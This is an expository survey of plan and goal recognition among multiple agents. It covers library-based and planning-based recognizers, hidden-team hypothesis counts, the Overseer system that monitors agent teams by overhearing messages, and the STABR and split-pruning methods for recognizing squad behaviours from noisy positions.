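# Plan and goal recognition in multi-agent settings: inferring what teammates and opponents are trying to achieve

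## The recognition problem, and why several agents make it harder

Plan recognition is the task of observing some of an agent's actions and inferring its goal and the sequence of actions it is using to reach it. This is the reverse of planning, which starts from a goal and searches for actions that lead to it. *Team Plan Recognition* (Rieffer-Champlin, 2023) traces the problem to 1978, when psychologists and artificial-intelligence researchers used AI tools to test theories of how people understand other people's actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) lists plan recognition as one of seven main ways for one agent to model another. Other methods include predicting the next action from past frequencies. Plan recognition is useful in dialogue systems, tutoring programs and security software.

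Most of this work concerns a single agent. A program that watches several agents must often infer who is working with whom as well as what each group wants. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives the example of two drones that fly toward neighbouring buildings. They may be surveying the area together, pursuing unrelated goals or coordinating an attack, and the first minutes of flight could look the same in every case.

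### What the observer has and what it returns

Researchers call the watching program the observer, or recognizer. Its main input is the trace, a record of each agent's observed actions at each time step. Turning raw sensor data into a trace is a separate problem called activity recognition, which Albrecht and Stone leave out of their survey. The observer also has a description of the initial state and a finite set of candidate goals. Most methods assume that the true goal is in that set, so if an agent has a goal outside it, the observer will treat the agent's behavior as an unusual way of pursuing one of the candidates.

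The observer's last input is some knowledge of how agents behave. This can be a plan library, which lists the plans the observer considers possible, or an action model, which a planner can use to construct plans that nobody wrote down in advance. An action model describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and its effects, which are the facts (called fluents) that the action makes true or false. For example, in a world of stacked blocks, lifting block T off block A requires that T is on A and nothing is on T. Afterwards, the fluent "T is on A" is false.

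Some observers return the subset of goals that the trace does not rule out. Others rank the goals or give each one a posterior, its probability given the observations. In *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*, Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues (2024) point out that the choice between a ranking and a probability distribution does not affect accuracy, but does affect how people and other systems interpret the answer. With several agents, the output is a hypothesis that explains the whole trace by specifying which agents form teams and which goal or plan each team pursues.

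Goal recognition ranks candidate goals by how well they explain the observed behaviour, while plan recognition also recovers the actions that lead to the goal. Many papers use the terms interchangeably, but an observer who can normally infer a goal from a plan may not be able to infer the plan from the goal. For example, an observer may be sure that a crew wants to put out a fire without knowing which member will fetch the water. Researchers also differ in how clearly they state their assumptions. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, reviewed the main papers on goal recognition that uses a model of the domain and found 20 assumptions that researchers make, often without stating them.

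An offline observer works on a finished trace, while an online observer revises its answer after each new observation, which it must do to help or hinder anyone in time. In either case, the trace can omit events that happened (missing observations) or contain entries that are wrong or that no plan of the observed agents explains (noisy observations). Masters and Vered found that researchers also use "noise" for real but wasteful behaviour, such as a detour, and warn that a method that tolerates detours may not handle errors from a faulty sensor.

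Recognition problems also differ in how the observed agents treat the observer. In keyhole recognition, they are unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. In intended recognition, they cooperate and try to make their purpose plain. Other agents hide their purpose or feign a different one. Keyhole recognition is the usual assumption, and an observer that relies on it against an opponent is easy to fool. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) reports that earlier methods also assume a passive observer, which cannot move or act to get a better view.

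### Matching actions against a plan library

Henry Kautz and James Allen gave the library method its classic form in 1986 by defining plan recognition as finding the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for all the observed actions. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, illustrates this with a library of four plans. Hiking involves going to the woods. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank, and cashing a check involves only going to the bank.

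Suppose the observer learns that someone has got a gun. Nothing follows deductively, because the library implies that hunters get guns, not that people with guns hunt. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete: every action is a step in some top-level plan, and the library contains that plan. The observer can then conclude that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. If the same person next goes to a bank, there are two explanations left: the person is robbing it, or is hunting and also cashing a check. Kautz prefers the explanation with fewer top-level plans, so the observer concludes that this is a robbery. If the observer knows from other evidence that there is no robbery, it concludes that the person is hunting and cashing a check. If several explanations tie for the fewest plans, it concludes only what they have in common.

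In this example, hunting trips and cashed checks are far more common than robberies, but the theory cannot represent that difference. Kautz concedes that capturing it is a major strength of probabilistic approaches. The completeness assumption also limits the method. It suits stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list every way of reaching a goal in advance, but not agents that improvise.

If the story has two people, and one gets the gun while the other goes to the bank, a single robbery explains both actions only if they are accomplices. The rule of preferring fewer plans then favors explanations in which people work together, and nothing in the library justifies that preference.

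### Recognition by planning

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with an action model and a planner. Each action has a cost, 1 by default, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A plan fits a trace if it contains the observed actions in the observed order, even with other actions in between. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a fits the trace b, d, a but not the trace b, d, c. The method can therefore handle missing observations in principle, because the planner fills the gaps. It keeps a goal if at least one of the lowest-cost plans for that goal fits the trace.

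In one of their examples, six lettered blocks are stacked in one tower, and an agent wants to build a tower from them that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E and pick up T. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. The three observed actions fit into a 14-action plan only for "tray", so the observer returns "tray" alone.

This test presumes an agent that never wastes a step. If the agent takes one detour, the observer may discard its true goal, or discard every goal. Ramírez and Geffner removed that weakness a year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), by computing a posterior for each goal with Bayes' rule:

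P(G|O) = α · P(O|G) · P(G)

Here P(G) is the prior, the probability of goal G before any observation, and P(O|G) is the likelihood, the probability of the trace O if the agent is pursuing G. The constant α makes the posteriors of all the goals add up to one. The hard part is the likelihood, and the method gets it from two plan costs. One is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that fits the trace. The other is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not. Let D be the first minus the second. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of each case falls exponentially with its cost, so that

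P(O|G) / P(not O|G) = exp(−βD)

Since the two probabilities add up to one, it follows that

P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βD))

The positive constant β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to prefer low-cost plans. If D is negative, following the observed actions is the lower-cost way to reach G, and the likelihood is above one half. If D is positive, the observed actions are a detour on the way to G.

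Suppose two goals, A and B, have equal priors and β = 1. For goal A, the lowest-cost plan that fits the trace costs 8 and the lowest-cost plan that does not fit it costs 10, so D = −2 and the likelihood is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. For goal B, the costs are 12 and 8, so D = 4 and the likelihood is about 0.018. The posterior of A is therefore 0.88/(0.88 + 0.018), or about 0.98. This result depends on the priors and on β. If B had a prior of 0.9, the posterior of A would fall to about 0.84. With equal priors and β = 0.1, which describes a much more wasteful agent, it would be only 0.58.

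The formula compares against the best plan that does not fit the trace, rather than the best plan overall, because the simpler comparison can fail to separate goals. Ramírez and Geffner imagine an agent on a grid that moves one cell up, with three possible goals above it: one straight ahead, one to the left and one to the right. The upward move lies on a shortest path to each goal, so comparing with the best plan overall cannot tell them apart. But the agent could also have started a shortest path to the left or right goal with a sideways move, whereas any other first move would lengthen the trip to the goal straight ahead. The upward move is therefore more likely if the agent is heading for that goal, and the formula ranks it first.

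The main example is a walk across an 11-by-11 grid toward one of six goals, A to F. The path is not the shortest to any of them, so the 2009 method would have rejected all six. Under the new method, A, B and C are the most likely goals for the first three steps, C and D lead after step 7, and only E, the true goal, remains likely after step 11. A falls behind because, after step 6, the shortest route to it that follows the observed path has length 7 + 3√2, about 11.2, while the shortest that avoids the observed path has length 1 + 5√2, about 8.1. For C the difference is only about 0.8. With β = 1, the observed path would be more than seven times as likely with C as the goal as with A.

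To obtain the two costs, the method adds a fluent for each observed action, which becomes true only when that action follows the previous observed one. An ordinary planner then runs twice for each candidate goal G, once with the last of these fluents required to be true, which yields a plan that fits the trace, and once with it required to be false, which yields a plan that does not.

The model assumes that actions are deterministic and that both agent and observer know the initial state. Its likelihood is also approximate, because it counts only the best plan that fits the trace and the best plan that does not. If a goal has four optimal plans and one of them fits the trace, the formula gives a likelihood of one half, although one quarter would be more natural.

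Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains, with 15 problems for each setting. In a block-stacking task with 20 candidate words, an observer that saw a tenth of the actions, roughly one action, always had the true word among its top choices, but on average six words tied for first. With half of the actions, about two words tied. These results came from a planner that guarantees optimal plans and took more than 20 minutes per problem. A fast planner without that guarantee took under a minute, but with half of the actions it had the true word among its top choices only 54 percent of the time. In a package-delivery domain, the fast planner matched the slow one at the same level of observation and took five seconds instead of more than 13 minutes. How much accuracy is lost by using a faster planner therefore depends on the domain, and this tradeoff matters a great deal when there are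 many hypotheses.

Instead of running a planner for every goal, some later recognizers count how many of each goal's landmarks the agent has already reached. Landmarks are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. A program can find a useful set of them quickly and needs to do so only once per problem (*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, 2026). But this method can be fragile. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) generated five different plans for building one block tower, randomly deleted half of the actions from each, and gave what remained to a leading landmark recognizer. It identified the right tower in only one of the five cases. A good recognizer can still fail with one agent pursuing one goal if the agent takes an unusual route.

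### Hidden teams

Several agents produce more observations, and many of their actions happen at the same time, so the observer has to track which events must come before others. Rieffer-Champlin counts this among the main reasons recognizing team plans takes much more computation. When the teams are unknown, the observer also has to consider the possible partitions of the agents into teams, with each agent in exactly one team.

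Four agents have 15 partitions. All four can form one team. Two teams are possible in seven ways, four with a single agent set apart and three with two pairs. Three teams are possible in six ways, one for each pair that stays together, and in the last partition everyone works alone. If each team can have any of ten goals, every additional team multiplies the number of hypotheses by ten:

| Teams | Partitions | Goal assignments per partition | Hypotheses |
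|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 100 | 700 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 15 | | 16,710 |

If every possible team has ten candidate goals, one agent gives ten hypotheses, five agents give 226,510, and eight give about 769 million. Thomas and colleagues calculate the general count by multiplying the teams' numbers of candidate goals for each way of dividing the agents into teams, then adding up the products. Long lists of goals can increase the count as much as extra agents do. Their test problem allows only six ways of assigning four agents to two labelled pairs, but with 1,092 candidate goals per pair it has 7,154,784 hypotheses. Better algorithms probably can't remove the difficulty in general, because matching a trace to team plans is NP-complete when the number of agents can vary, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

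Running a single-agent recognizer on each agent separately works if everyone acts alone, and for four agents it requires only 40 goal scores. In a team, though, one member's actions may make sense only in light of another's. For example, an agent that unlocks a door for a teammate and walks away has done nothing toward any goal of its own. Albrecht and Stone note that the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities when agents choose independently, but not when their choices are correlated. That correlation is evidence that the agents are working as a team, and an observer that multiplies separate probabilities discards it.

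An observer can instead score each possible team with each possible goal and combine the scores. Four agents can form 15 different teams, counting single agents, so with ten goals the observer scores 150 pairs rather than 16,710 complete hypotheses. But adding the scores works only if one team's success does not depend on what another team is doing. That condition fails when teams compete for the same tools or block each other's way, as opponents do on purpose.

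Priors also become harder to choose. With one agent, equal priors express a lack of information about its goal, but equal priors over the 16,710 hypotheses build in a strong assumption about teamwork. They give a probability of about 60 percent to the partition in which all four agents work alone and 0.06 percent to the one in which all four work together. If each partition instead had the same prior, divided equally among its goal assignments, both would have a probability of about 7 percent. When the observer has only a short trace, the choice between these priors can change its conclusions about who is cooperating.

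Four measures recur in the experiments. Accuracy is usually the share of problems in which the top-ranked hypothesis is correct, and Thomas and colleagues report it separately for the teams, the goals and both together. Abdelwahed and colleagues count the share of candidate goals that the recognizer correctly accepts or rejects, so a recognizer that picks a wrong goal instead of the right one from twenty candidates still scores 90 percent. Precision is the share of the returned goals or plans that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that the recognizer returns. Latency is the number of observed steps before the top-ranked hypothesis is correct.

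## Following a team by overhearing its messages

An observer that already knows who belongs to which team does not have to consider different ways of dividing the agents into teams, and it can treat one agent's behaviour as evidence about its teammates. In *Tracking Dynamic Team Activity*, Tambe (1996) used this idea to replace separate models of individual agents with one model of the team's joint goals and plans. In *Some Challenges in Tracking Agent Teams*, Tambe and Brodersohn-Ostrovich describe a simulated fighter pilot facing four enemy aircraft, which split into two pairs and turn in opposite directions to trap the pilot between them. No model of a single aircraft can represent this manoeuvre. The pilot program spent 71 percent of its time on tracking and failed to recognize the trap when it used four separate models, but it spent only 18 percent and recognized the trap when it used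 a single team model.

That program could watch the aircraft move. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) addresses a harder case, where the observer has only the occasional messages that teammates send each other. Its program, Overseer, followed a team of 11 software agents through a simulated evacuation of civilians: eight helicopter pilots, a route planner, an agent that looked up enemy threats and an agent that took orders from a human commander. Four research groups had built the agents, which ran on computers in different parts of the United States. In some trial runs, the human operators had to make frantic phone calls between states to find out whether the mission was working.

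Overhearing a team's existing messages avoids the extra traffic and software changes needed to have every agent report what it is doing. Kaminka and colleagues estimate that regular reports would have required about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run, and reports of every change about 2,000. The agents normally exchanged about 100. Reporting would also have required changes to software that several laboratories had already installed.

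### Plans, teams and messages

Overseer uses two hierarchies, one of plans and one of teams. The plan hierarchy is a plan library of about 40 team plans, in which large plans break down into smaller ones and links show which plan can follow which. The top plan is to evacuate the civilians. Below it are steps such as processing orders, flying the route and carrying out manoeuvres at the landing zone. The team hierarchy divides the task force into subteams, including one for transport helicopters and one for their escorts. Each plan is labelled with the team responsible for it.

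The operators had already written both hierarchies in order to coordinate the agents. Overseer could therefore count on a correct plan library.

The messages came from STEAM, Tambe's (1997) general model of teamwork. Under STEAM, an agent that privately learns that a joint plan should end must tell its teammates. But agents also weigh the drawbacks of sending a message, so they often change state without announcing it. On average, Overseer intercepted one message for every 20 changes of state across the team.

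Each message named a plan and indicated whether the sender was starting or ending it. Overseer relied on these announcements being true and on nobody trying to hide them, which was reasonable because the observer belonged to the team's own operator.

### Learning from messages and from silence

An agent's state at any moment is a path through the plan hierarchy, from the top plan down to the smallest step the agent is carrying out. For each plan, Overseer tracks the probability that the agent is carrying it out and the probability that the agent has finished it but not started the next one. Kaminka and colleagues call the second condition "blocked", since the agent may be waiting for a message or sending one.

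Overseer also stores two numbers for each transition between plans. For a transition from plan W to plan X, π is the probability that X comes next once W has ended, and μ is the probability that the agent announces the change. Overseer can estimate both by counting how often each event happened in earlier runs.

When the observer overhears that X has begun, its new belief in X is proportional to

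Σ μ(W,X) · π(W,X) · b(W, blocked)

The sum covers every plan W that can come before X, and b(W, blocked) is the previous belief that the agent had finished W without starting the next plan. If X appears only once in the hierarchy, its probability becomes 1. But the plan for landing troops appears twice, once for picking people up and once for dropping them off. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the agent has just finished flying to the pickup point, and a 0.1 probability that it has just finished flying to the drop-off point. If μ and π are the same for both transitions, then after a landing message the probability is 0.75 that the agent is landing for the pickup and 0.25 that it is landing for the drop-off.

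When Overseer overhears an announcement that X has ended, it does a similar calculation over the plans that can follow X. It then adjusts the probabilities of the larger plans that contain the new step and of the smaller steps within it.

When there is no message, Overseer relies on the average duration of each step. It assumes that a step averaging d time units has a probability of 1 − exp(−1/d) of ending in the next unit, no matter how long it has already lasted. A flight that takes 60 units on average therefore has a 1.7 percent chance of ending in the next unit and a 63 percent chance of ending within 60.

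The observer's conclusion from this depends on μ. If agents never announce the transition to the next plan, the observer shifts all of that 63 percent to the next plan. If they always announce it, the observer shifts none of it, because silence then shows that the next plan has not begun.

These calculations are fast because they use only the current probabilities, not the history of the mission. For one agent, the work at each time step grows in proportion to the number of plans and transitions. A general-purpose probabilistic network for the same problem could require time that grows exponentially with the square of the number of plans. This speed depends on a crude model of time, even though some flights in the evacuation took 15 seconds and others almost two minutes, depending on the route.

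### One model for the whole team

The first version of Overseer kept a separate copy of the plan hierarchy for each agent and updated it only from that agent's own messages. This kept computation low, since it grew only in proportion to the number of agents. But this version identified the correct state less than 4 percent of the time on average. Some agents sent only one or two messages in a whole mission, so Overseer had to estimate their progress almost entirely from average durations.

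Tracking agents separately takes a lot of computation when the observer links their models so that it can use evidence about one agent to update its beliefs about the others. Eleven agents form 55 pairs, and each pair needs a link for every plan the two carry out together, so the work grows at least with the square of the number of agents. The number of possible combinations of the agents' steps grows much faster. If each of 11 agents could be at any of ten steps, there would be 100 billion combinations.

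Kaminka and colleagues avoid most of this work by assuming coherence, meaning that teammates agree on which joint plan they are carrying out. If all 11 agents must be at the same one of those ten steps, only ten hypotheses remain. The YOYO* algorithm builds in this assumption by using a single plan hierarchy for all the agents. The probability of a plan is now the probability that the whole team responsible for it is carrying it out.

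Suppose one transport pilot announces the start of transport operations. YOYO* infers that the entire transport subteam has started. It then moves up the hierarchy to the landing-zone manoeuvres, which the transport and escort subteams carry out together, and back down to the escorts' part of that plan. The algorithm is named for this movement up and down. The pilot's message thus raises the probability that the escorts have begun escort operations, even if no escort has sent a message.

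When Overseer tracks a single agent, it divides a plan's probability among the alternative first steps. YOYO* assigns the full probability to both subteams' steps, because the subteams act at the same time.

The shared model also makes messages easier to predict. Nobody can say in advance which helicopter will reach the civilians first, but the pilot of the one that does will tell the others. In YOYO*, μ is the probability that at least one team member announces a transition, so the observer does not need to predict who will speak.

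The shared model used much less memory. The same researchers counted 66 plan entries in the shared model and 726 in the separate models for 11 agents in a 2001 conference paper, *Monitoring Deployed Agent Teams*. Each additional agent added one entry to the shared system, for its place in the team hierarchy, but 66 to the system with separate models. Their workshop paper from the year before, *A Fly on the Wall*, gives 496 entries for the separate models, so the reported saving is either about 86 or about 91 percent. The saving depends on how many plans the agents share, and a combined hierarchy would save nothing if every agent had completely different plans.

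The running time depends on how many agents speak at once. With M plans and N agents, a time step with no messages takes work proportional to M, and a step with one message takes work proportional to M + N. In the worst case, every agent announces a different plan at once, and the work grows with N + M² + MN. A typical evacuation lasted about 900 time steps, and Kaminka and colleagues expected announcements about different plans in only one of those steps, from three agents. They compared speed by counting operations rather than measuring seconds.

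### When teammates disagree

Coherence allows two agents to follow different sequences of steps at their own pace, as long as both sequences belong to the same joint plan. But YOYO* cannot represent one pilot starting the landing-zone manoeuvres while a teammate who should have joined in is still flying the route.

Agents on the same team can end up following different plans. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes two cases from a battlefield simulation. In one, a faulty sensor caused a helicopter pilot agent to miss a waypoint, so it flew on with the scout while another attacker landed as planned. In the other, a pilot agent never received the message to join an attack and stayed behind indefinitely. The agents did not notice either failure. Preliminary results suggested that more than 30 percent of the failures reported in the simulations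 involved a breakdown in the relationships between agents.

YOYO* can detect some disagreements even though it cannot represent them. If a message refers to a plan that fits no state in which the team agrees, it can announce a failure. Kaminka and Tambe showed that an observer that looks for agreement in this way can avoid false alarms but may miss real disagreements. *A Fly on the Wall* adds that YOYO* cannot represent explanations of the failures it detects.

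An overhearing system might not notice that the pilot never received the message. It would hear the scout's call to attack and infer that everyone had joined. The pilot's silence would not look suspicious, because most agents are silent most of the time. Assuming coherence therefore helps an observer follow a team that is working well, but it can hide the problems an operator most needs to know about.

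### How accurate it was

Kaminka and colleagues tested Overseer on ten complete missions of 10 to 20 minutes each. At 22 to 45 points in each mission, they compared the program's most likely hypothesis with the team's true state. Adding coherence, without any information about durations or expected messages, raised accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points over the separate models. The program still had to choose at random among the remaining hypotheses, and most of its choices were wrong.

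Adding average durations to coherence improved the results, and adding predictions about messages usually improved them more. Overseer learned these predictions by recording which plans agents announced in an earlier mission. With the predictions, often only one or two hypotheses remained, so even a random choice did better than an informed choice among the 10 to 20 that remained without the predictions.

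The pattern reversed in two missions where more agents crashed or stopped responding, and durations were more accurate than predictions. Overseer had learned its predictions from successful missions, and they did not cover the messages agents send while recovering from a failure. Combining coherence, durations and predictions beat every simpler version in all ten missions, with accuracy averaging 84 percent and ranging from 72 to 97 percent.

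The researchers also tested Overseer with a random 10 percent of messages hidden from it, though the team still received them. They ran three trials for each of three missions and lowered Overseer's assumed probability of hearing an expected message from 1 to 0.9, because at 1 it could wait indefinitely for a message it had missed. Accuracy fell by less than 8 percent in two missions and by slightly more than 10 percent in the third. These gaps were random and fairly small. Longer gaps in records of actions call for other methods, such as the constraint solving described later.

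Five people with no experience of the evacuation system tried the same task on those three missions. They had the same messages, both hierarchies, the average durations and no time limit, and were right about 60 percent of the time. Their reference material did not include the message patterns that Overseer had learned, so the comparison somewhat favours the program. The only expert was Kaminka, who already knew the test missions. Overseer did better than Kaminka in two missions and much worse in the third, where Kaminka's accuracy held steady and the program's fell to 72 percent. This is encouraging, but one expert and three missions are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that Overseer performs as well as human experts.

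Overseer also had an advantage over an observer of human teams, because every message used a fixed format and named a plan in its library. In *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath (2025) point out that people's natural communication is not designed for AI systems to understand. An observer of a human team has to work out what a remark means before using it as evidence about a plan. Later work approaches this problem with language models.

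## Recognizing squads from noisy movement data

Overseer had information about which agents belonged to which team, and the messages it overheard named the agents' plans. An observer that tracks soldiers on a map has only their positions at each time step, so it has to work out who is moving together as well as what they are doing, and the answer can change whenever a squad divides. Gita Sukthankar and Katia Sycara built two connected systems to do this. STABR turns positions into teams and labelled behaviours. The second system takes teams and behaviours as input and matches them against a library of team plans. Both work offline, and *Activity Recognition for Agent Teams* (Sukthankar, 2007) presents them as parts of one approach that can also cope with bystanders.

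### Fitting formations to positions

Squads often move in recognizable shapes. Soldiers approaching a building, for example, may walk in single file. Sukthankar and Sycara (2005), in *Identifying Physical Team Behaviors from Spatial Relationships*, use templates that a person draws in advance to describe behaviours. Each template records the relative positions and types of 3 to 15 people and objects, and which of them must have a clear line of sight to each other.

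The program can move, rotate and resize a template but cannot bend it, so two matched points are enough to place the whole template. Suppose a template shows four soldiers in a straight line, one unit apart, and the program guesses that the first two are the people at (10, 10) and (10, 14) on a map marked in metres. The other two should then be at (10, 18) and (10, 22). The guess gets a vote for each person or object in the template that has something of a compatible type near its predicted position. Broken lines of sight lower the score. The program accepts a guess when about three-quarters of the template finds a match, so it would accept this one even if the fourth soldier were out of view. It also rejects guesses that resize a template too far, because four people a kilometre apart are not a squad in formation.

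Most guesses are wrong. The test maps contained about 100 people and objects, and about 95 percent of them had nothing to do with any one template. The program deals with this through RANSAC (random sample consensus), a method common in computer vision, which makes many random guesses from as few points as possible and keeps those that score well. If ε is the share of irrelevant points on the map, a random pair of points is relevant with probability (1 − ε)². To find the best match with probability P, the program needs

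m = log(1 − P) / log(1 − (1 − ε)²)

guesses. With ε = 0.95 and P = 0.99, that is 1,840, which took a fraction of a second. A more flexible template that needed three matched points would require almost 37,000.

Rigid templates miss some variations. In a flanking manoeuvre, two soldiers pin down an enemy while two others move to a better firing position. The flanking template worked on a new map with extra soldiers, but it failed when the two pairs fired from a different angle than the template's. A designer would have to draw another template or allow more flexible ones.

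A snapshot also cannot show behaviour that unfolds over time, such as bounding overwatch, in which half of a squad advances while the other half stands guard, and then they swap roles. White and Bölöni, in *Automatic Analysis of Embodied Team Actions*, point out that an observer must see at least two advances, because anything shorter looks like a team splitting or merging. To capture changes over time, Sukthankar and Sycara (2006), in *Robust Recognition of Physical Team Behaviors using Spatio-temporal Models*, combined templates with hidden Markov models, which represent a behaviour as a series of unseen stages with probabilities for moving between them. In tests on pairs of people playing a modified shooting game, the combination helped most with behaviours that look alike in snapshots. Models of this kind also worked on other real-world data, but Luotsinen and Bölöni (2008), in *Role-Based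 Teamwork Activity Recognition in Observations of Embodied Agent Actions*, describe them as brittle.

### Finding teams whose membership changes

Four agents can be divided into teams in 15 ways, so if they can regroup at each of ten time steps, there are about 577 billion possible histories. Grouping agents by how close together they are is simpler, but it fails when two subteams pass each other, as they regularly do in bounding overwatch.

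STABR (Simultaneous Team Assignment and Behavior Recognition) looks for teams and their behaviours at the same time. Sukthankar and Sycara (2006), in *Simultaneous Team Assignment and Behavior Recognition from Spatio-temporal Agent Traces*, argue that this is necessary because a team behaviour is a pattern in the whole group's movement, so the observer needs to know who is in the team before it can name the behaviour.

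STABR again uses RANSAC, this time to propose candidate team assignments at selected time steps, so it doesn't have to consider every partition at every step. It then uses dynamic programming to find a simple explanation of the whole record, building it from the best explanations of shorter stretches. Suppose there are ten candidate assignments at each of 50 steps. They can form 10⁵⁰ sequences, but if the score of each assignment depends only on the one before it, dynamic programming needs just 4,900 comparisons. The result shows which team each agent was in at each moment and what it was doing. If the random search never proposes the true assignment, however, the later calculation cannot recover it.

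In simulated military manoeuvres, STABR assigned agents to teams and recognized behaviours better than grouping by distance did. Grouping by distance is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores movement over time. White and Bölöni improved it by grouping agents at every moment of a full bounding cycle and keeping the grouping with the smallest total spread over the cycle. Their method needs the two subteams to be clearly apart only once, but it assumes that there are exactly two subteams and that no agent switches between them during the cycle.

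### Plans that split and merge

Once the observer knows the teams and their behaviours, it can try to infer which plans they are following. Sukthankar and Sycara (2008) introduced the second system in *Hypothesis Pruning and Ranking for Large Plan Recognition Problems*. It needs a trace for each team that lists the team's behaviours in order and the agents taking part in each one. STABR can supply these traces, and so can simpler rules, such as treating all agents doing the same thing at the same time as one team. Unlike the exact-cover search in the next section, the system treats the team assignments it receives as correct.

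The library stores each plan as an AND/OR tree. An AND node requires all of the steps below it, and an OR node requires one of them. Arrows show which steps must come before others. The leaves are behaviours an observer can see, such as advancing or attacking. The library also records how many agents each plan needs to start.

Two special nodes represent changes in the team. A SPLIT node sends subteams of given sizes to carry out other plans from the library, while any remaining agents continue with the original plan. A RECRUIT node makes the team wait until enough agents have finished other tasks and can join it. One example plan starts with four agents and recruits four more. It then sends four agents to one subplan and two to another, leaving two to wait. When a plan ends, its agents become available to other teams.

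The observer has to infer a SPLIT or RECRUIT node from a change in a team's size. Following one soldier through the whole trace does not help much, because that soldier may take part in a series of unrelated plans.

The system treats a team that disbands as having abandoned its plan, and if the members regroup, it treats them as starting a new one. This crudely represents breakdowns that YOYO* could not represent at all. But the method for ruling out plans after a split works only if the agents don't abandon their plan during the split.

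### Using a split to rule out plans

Testing each trace against every plan is slow, so the system first builds two lookup tables from the plan library. One lists the pairs of behaviours that can follow each other within a plan, along with the plans that allow each pair. The other pairs the last behaviour before a team splits with the first behaviour of the new subteam, and lists the subplans that allow each pair. The system fills both tables in a single pass through the library, before it receives any observations.

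Take a library with these four plans:

| Plan | Agents needed to start | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 6 | Advance; two agents split off for flanking; the rest attack |
| Withdrawal | 6 | Defend; two agents split off as a decoy; the rest retreat |
| Flanking | 2 | Wheel; attack |
| Decoy | 2 | Wheel; attack |

Six agents advance, then two wheel and attack while the other four attack from where they are. The two agents' trace fits flanking and decoy equally well, and more observations of them would not help, because their movements look the same under both plans.

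The drop from six agents to four suggests a split. The observer looks up "advance, then wheel" in the table of splits and finds flanking as the only match. It removes the decoy plan because a decoy team must split from a team that was defending. The larger team's own trace, "advance, then attack", leaves assault as its only possible plan.

Team sizes help the observer identify where a team may have split. A plan that needs more agents than the observer currently sees may still be possible, because some members may already have left the team.

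### How much work the tables save

Sukthankar and Sycara tested the system on simulated military scenarios with 100 agents. The default library had 20 randomly generated plans and ten observable behaviours, and an average of 12 teams acted in parallel. Each pair of behaviours in the table of splits matched an average of 1.14 plans, so a single observed split could reduce the 20 candidates to one or two. Each pair in the other table matched an average of 2.87.

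They measured work by counting how often the program compared an observation with a leaf of a plan tree, and averaged the results over 100 experiments. With no tables, or with only the table of splits, the work grew roughly in proportion to the size of the library. With both tables it stayed almost constant, because few plans could explain a set of related traces however large the library was. The default scenario took 0.14 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. The tables did not change how the work grew with the number of teams or the depth of the plans, but they greatly reduced the amount of work.

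These experiments tested speed more than accuracy. The program always found the correct plan, with or without the tables, and rarely returned a wrong one alongside it. Sukthankar and Sycara consider random libraries a pessimistic test, because real plans have more regular structure, which should make the tables more effective. But random plans may be easier to tell apart. Real drills can share opening moves, and then a pair of early behaviours would rule out far fewer plans.

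### Ranking when observations are wrong

Removing plans is safe only if the observations are correct. Suppose a sensor error makes the six agents' advance look like defending. The table of splits now points to the decoy plan, so the observer removes flanking, the true plan. The larger team appears to defend and then attack, which no plan in the library allows, so the observer has no explanation left for this behavior.

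Sukthankar and Sycara cite error rates of 5 to 40 percent for systems that classify people's behaviour from cameras, satellite positioning or wireless signals. If errors are independent, a trace of ten behaviours has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one error at the low end of that range, and a 99 percent chance at the high end. A single error is often enough to disrupt recognition because, judging by the figures for the default library, a random pair of behaviours is compatible with a given plan only about a tenth of the time.

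They argue that missing observations are less dangerous, because a transition that is absent from the trace cannot remove a plan. This holds when the trace starts late or stops early, but not when the gap is in the middle. In one of their example plans, behaviour A leads to B or C and then to D. If the sensor misses the middle step, the trace shows A followed directly by D, and the observer would remove the plan.

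Their remedy is to rank the plans without removing any. Each plan gets points for every observed transition it allows, whether within a trace or across a split. All transitions count equally unless the observer knows more about its sensors. The sum approximates the logarithm of the plan's likelihood if transitions are independent. They are not quite independent, since one misread behaviour usually spoils both the transition before it and the one after.

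In the example with the sensor error, the decoy plan gets two points, one for the apparent split and one for "wheel, then attack". Flanking gets only the second point. The ranking therefore puts the wrong plan first, but flanking is still on the list when a slower and more careful recognizer checks the candidates in order. That recognizer must also tolerate errors, or it will reject flanking, the true plan. Some of the planner-based methods described later can tolerate such errors.

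### What a place in the top 10 percent is worth

Sukthankar and Sycara tested the ranking with a library of 100 plans. They randomly replaced observed behaviours with ones drawn from the ten possible behaviours, varying the chance of replacement from 0 to 50 percent. At 50 percent, about 45 percent of the labels were wrong, since a random replacement is sometimes correct, and only about 30 percent of transitions had both behaviours right. Even then, the correct plan's average rank over 100 trials was 5.2. The table of splits alone was fairly effective, and adding transitions within each trace improved the ranking considerably.

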